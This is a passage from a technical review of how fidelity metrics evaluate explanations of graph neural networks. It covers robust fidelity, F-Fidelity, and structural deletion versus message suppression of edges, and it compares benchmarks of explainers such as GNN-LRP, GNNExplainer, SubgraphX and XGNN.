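They define an explanation as good if, once we know that the graph contains it, the rest of the graph adds almost no information about the label. They prove that Fidelity+ minus Fidelity− ranks explanations correctly in an idealised case, where the label depends only on whether a fixed subgraph is present and the classifier is right about every possible graph. But a trained GNN is usually right only about graphs similar to those it was trained on.

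Distribution shift can also distort the explanations themselves. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) criticises mask-based explainers for running the GNN on graphs that differ from its training data. It lists several methods that try to avoid this, including ProxyExplainer, which builds realistic substitute graphs.

### Removing a little at a time

Zheng and colleagues presented a repair, robust fidelity, at ICLR in 2024. Instead of removing a whole explanation, they remove a random part of it, and instead of removing everything else, they remove a random part of the rest:

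robust Fidelity+ = average of [p(G) − p(G without a random share α₁ of the explanation's edges)]

robust Fidelity− = average of [p(G) − p(the explanation plus a random share α₂ of the other edges)]

Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the ordinary scores. With α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, the graph never changes and both scores are 0. Zheng and colleagues used α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9 and averaged over 50 random samples. If a molecule has 30 bonds and the explanation has 10, ordinary Fidelity+ removes all 10 and ordinary Fidelity− removes the other 20. The robust versions remove about one of the 10 and about two of the 20, so the altered molecules stay close to real ones.

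They tested the scores on explanations of known quality. To make these, they took the known motifs in four datasets, including the molecule data they call MUTAG, and damaged them step by step, removing between 0% and 90% of their edges and adding irrelevant ones. They then computed the rank correlation between each score and the number of edits separating the explanation from the true motif. A perfect Fidelity+ would have a correlation of −1, because a worse explanation should always score lower.

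| Data and target GNN | Ordinary Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles, GCN | 0.229 | −0.990 |
| BA-2motif, GCN | −0.924 | −1.000 |
| MUTAG, GCN | −0.190 | −1.000 |
| MUTAG, GIN | −1.000 | −1.000 |
| Tree-Grid, GIN | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On MUTAG with a GCN, ordinary Fidelity+ was almost useless for ranking the explanations, while the robust version ranked them perfectly. With a GIN on Tree-Grid, a dataset of trees with small grids attached, both versions failed completely and gave the most damaged explanations the best scores. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the GIN had not learned this task well enough to generalise.

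The test covers less than the near-perfect correlations suggest. Zheng and colleagues computed each correlation with the share of added edges held fixed, then averaged the results. This checks whether a score reflects missing motif edges, but not whether it penalises superfluous ones. They acknowledge that the robust scores still don't account for size. The test also assumes that the GNN relies on the known motif, which may not be true.

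### Preparing the model for missing parts

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems that robust fidelity doesn't solve. Some models are unreliable even after a small change to the graph, and removing a fixed share of a large explanation can still change the graph a lot.

An older solution, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), trains a new model on data with the explainer's selections removed. But the new model can learn to predict the label from where the gaps are. If an explainer always cuts the left side from pictures of cats and the right side from pictures of dogs, the new model can tell cats from dogs by the position of the gap. ROAR also needs a new model for every explainer.

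F-Fidelity trains the existing model a little further on inputs with random parts missing. The missing parts don't depend on any explainer, so they can't leak the class in this way, and one round of training is enough to compare many explainers. The method then applies the robust scores but never removes more than β, the share of the input removed during the extra training. Suppose an input has 100 elements, the explanation has 40, and β is 0.1. Removing half the explanation would take out 20 elements, so F-Fidelity removes only a quarter of it, which is 10 elements.

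Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity on explanations they had made gradually worse by adding noise. The main tests used images, time series and text, not graphs. For one explainer on the image dataset CIFAR-100, the correlation with the true order should have been −1. It was 0.81 for ordinary fidelity, 0.99 for ROAR, 0.20 for robust fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. Only F-Fidelity ranked the explanations broadly in the right order, though far from perfectly. On the text dataset SST2, ordinary fidelity ranked them perfectly, so distribution shift doesn't always distort the ranking.

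Under idealised assumptions, F-Fidelity can also estimate how large an explanation should be. As the explanation grows, the score rises until the explanation includes all the most influential elements, and later falls.

The extra training is a drawback for auditing because F-Fidelity runs its tests on the adjusted model, while the explanations describe the original one. If the adjusted model has learned to use other evidence when parts are missing, an accurate explanation of the original can score badly.

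### Two ways to remove an edge

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) shows that "removing an edge" has at least two meanings, but all these scores are based on the assumption that it has one. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the edges, such as each node's number of neighbours. Message suppression leaves the graph as it is and sets the information travelling along the edge to zero.

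Suppose a node receives the values 3, 6 and 9 from its neighbours A, B and C, and averages them. Removing the edges from A and B gives different results:

| | Weight of C's value | Result at the node |
|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 1/3 | (3 + 6 + 9) / 3 = 6 |
| Structural deletion of A's and B's edges | 1 | 9 |
| Message suppression on A's and B's edges | 1/3 | 9 / 3 = 3 |

The result rises by 3 in one case and falls by 3 in the other, so the two edges can seem to lower or raise the output, depending on how a programmer implements their removal.

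Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two kinds of removal always give the same result if two conditions hold in every layer and the readout uses only the nodes' final features. First, adding a zero message must not change the layer's combined message, which is true of a sum but not an average. Second, the weight of each message must not depend on which other edges exist. A GIN that sums its messages meets both conditions. A GCN breaks the second because it scales messages by the nodes' degrees, and so does a graph attention network because it normalises attention weights across a node's neighbours.

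To find out whether this matters in practice, they ranked edges with integrated gradients in two ways, based on structural deletion and on message suppression, and tested each ranking under both kinds of removal. In each test, they removed between 10% and 50% of the top-ranked edges and measured the area under the curve of the output's change. They trained 40 models for each combination of dataset and architecture, with 10 random seeds at each of four depths.

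In all nine combinations with a GIN, the two kinds of removal agreed to within rounding error, as the proof implies. Eleven combinations with GCNs or the attention network GATv2 had models good enough to test. In nine of them, each ranking did better under the kind of removal used to build it. The table shows some of the results for the score of the predicted class. A positive number means that the ranking did better than the other one under its own kind of removal.

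| Data and target GNN | Lead of the structural ranking under structural deletion | Lead of the message ranking under message suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 |
| MUTAG, GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 |
| Synthetic distance task, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 |
| BA-2motif, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 |

For Mutagenicity with a GCN, researchers would prefer different rankings depending on whether they tested only with structural deletion or only with message suppression. In the last two rows, the message ranking had the higher average under both tests.

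Other experimental choices also changed some of these results. The main experiment treats each bond as two directed edges and can remove one direction without the other, which has no chemical meaning. When Di Mauro and colleagues removed both directions together, each ranking did best under its own kind of removal in all eleven combinations. Measuring the change in probability instead of in the raw class score changed the outcome for some datasets.

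The pattern was weaker for GNNExplainer. Its two versions each outperformed the other under their own kind of removal in only four of the eleven combinations. Repeated runs on the same graph often produced quite different rankings, so Di Mauro and colleagues treat this part as exploratory.

They think the choice between the two kinds of removal depends on the test's purpose. Structural deletion suits a chemist who wants to know what the GNN would predict if a bond were absent, while message suppression suits someone who wants to know how much the GNN uses the information that crosses the bond. They recommend stating which kind a test uses, and trying both if the purpose doesn't make the choice clear.

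The study didn't include GNN-LRP or Gem, but the distinction affects both. GNN-LRP keeps the original connection weights, which is closer to message suppression, so testing it with structural deletion on a GCN could put it at a disadvantage. For Gem, the choice between the two could change the distilled masks as well as the scores.

### What broad comparisons found

In their survey, Yuan and colleagues compared the fidelity of seven explainers. One was SubgraphX, which searches connected subgraphs and scores them with Shapley values. Some of the survey's authors also developed SubgraphX. The table shows Fidelity+ at a sparsity of 0.7, where each explainer may select 30% of the graph.

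| Explainer | Graph-SST2 (sentences) | BBBP (molecules) | BA-2motif | BA-Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.315 | 0.452 | 0.864 | 0.317 |
| GNN-GI | 0.257 | 0.305 | 0.047 | 0.172 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.136 | 0.086 | 0.513 | 0.339 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.497 | 0.293 |
| PGExplainer | 0.189 | 0.146 | 0.113 | 0.202 |
| Random selection | 0.092 | 0.121 | 0.490 | 0.188 |

GNN-LRP had the best score on BA-Shapes but did worse than random selection on BBBP. On both real datasets in the table, it did much worse than GNN-GI, the gradient baseline that it beat in the node-flipping test for sentiment. One possible reason is that the test in the table needs a fixed selection of nodes or edges, so it can't use walk scores to account for how the value of one node depends on the others. The choice of γ and the different target GNNs may also have contributed. The survey recommends GNN-LRP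 only for real-world data, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

Random selection scored 0.490 on BA-2motif, roughly a drop in predicted probability from certainty to an even split between the two classes. Removing 30% of the edges at random will usually break the motif, so a good test should find part of this drop. The rest may come from distribution shift, and the score can't separate the two effects.

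Amara and colleagues compared eleven ways of scoring edges in GraphFramEx, including simple baselines. They restricted the study to classifying nodes and to explanations of single predictions, because few model-level methods existed. The best method depended on the data:

- On ten public real-world datasets, the plain gradient had the best characterization score overall and was also the fastest.
- On synthetic data with planted motifs, personalised PageRank did best. It ranks edges by their position relative to the target node and never uses the GNN.
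- On a graph of eBay transactions with 289,000 nodes, GNNExplainer was best at explaining why the GNN had correctly flagged transactions as fraud.

The PageRank result fits the warning by Faber and colleagues that a program can sometimes find a planted motif without running the GNN.

Most methods produced subgraphs that were enough to preserve the prediction, but few found parts whose removal changed it. Only the plain gradient, distance from the target node, and occlusion had a Fidelity+ above 0.6 in any setting. Occlusion deletes one edge at a time and records the change in the prediction, much like the first step of Gem's distillation. Occlusion scored best when Amara and colleagues explained the GNN's own predictions with unweighted subgraphs, but it took about 10,000 times as long as the plain gradient.

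In *Measuring What Matters* (July 2026), Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues ran eight explainers on ten tasks and generated about two million explanations. The tasks included predicting numbers as well as classes, for both nodes and edges. The researchers measured how many changes, up to 100, it takes to alter a prediction when the most important elements are changed first. They also measured "pertinence", the share of steps at which removing elements in the explainer's order lowers the output further than removing them in a random order.

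Suppose the output after removing one, two, three and four edges is 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in the explainer's order, and 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.35 in a random order. The explainer's order gives a lower output at three of the four steps and ties at the other. Ties count as failures, so its pertinence is 0.75. Comparing with random orders partly controls for distribution shift, because both graphs have lost the same number of edges at every step, but one graph's shape can still be more unusual than the other's.

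The averages for classifying nodes were:

| Explainer | Pertinence, edges | Pertinence, node features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| LRP (scores for nodes and edges) | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Plain gradient | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.52 |

Nerini and colleagues recommend gradient times input as the default because integrated gradients took about 100 times as long for little improvement. GNNExplainer ranked node features well but ranked edges hardly better than chance.

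The benchmark by Nerini and colleagues left out many methods designed for graphs. An explainer had to handle every type of task, score both edges and features, and have an explicit open-source licence. GNN-LRP, PGExplainer and SubgraphX did not meet these requirements. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements bias the selection. Their result supports gradient times input over the seven other explainers they ran, but it doesn't show that simple gradients outperform walk-based explanations. Their software is also proprietary, which makes it harder for others to add the missing methods.

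### Which methods the comparisons ran

| Comparison | GNN-LRP | XGNN | Gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnake and colleagues, node flipping | yes | no | no |
| Survey by Yuan and colleagues | yes | no | no |
| Amara and colleagues, GraphFramEx | no | no | no |
| Nerini and colleagues | no (ordinary LRP only) | no | no |
| Di Mauro and colleagues | no | no | no |

Amara and colleagues list XGNN among the explainers in the survey by Yuan and colleagues. The survey describes XGNN and includes it in its software library, but reports no fidelity results for it. Gem's scores come from papers on competing methods and from the benchmark by Kosan and colleagues.

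Researchers could run the same fidelity test on GNN-LRP and Gem. They would choose a number of edges, use Gem to select that many, and use GNN-LRP's walk scores to find a subgraph of the same size with high relevance. They would then run both subgraphs through the same target GNN, removing edges in the same way.

Neither form of fidelity applies to XGNN, because both compare the GNN's output on a particular input graph before and after an alteration. XGNN's graph isn't part of any input, so there is nothing to remove it from and no original prediction to preserve. Researchers report the class probability that the GNN gives XGNN's graph. This resembles the keep-only test because the GNN runs on the explanation alone, but it measures how strongly the graph scores for a class, not how well it accounts for an existing prediction.

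One could look for XGNN's graph in real inputs and remove it. This works only if the graph occurs in them. When researchers searched a set of molecules for 40 XGNN graphs, they found just one. Model-level methods can avoid this problem if they take their patterns from real data. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* uses its masking test to compute both forms of fidelity for whole classes.
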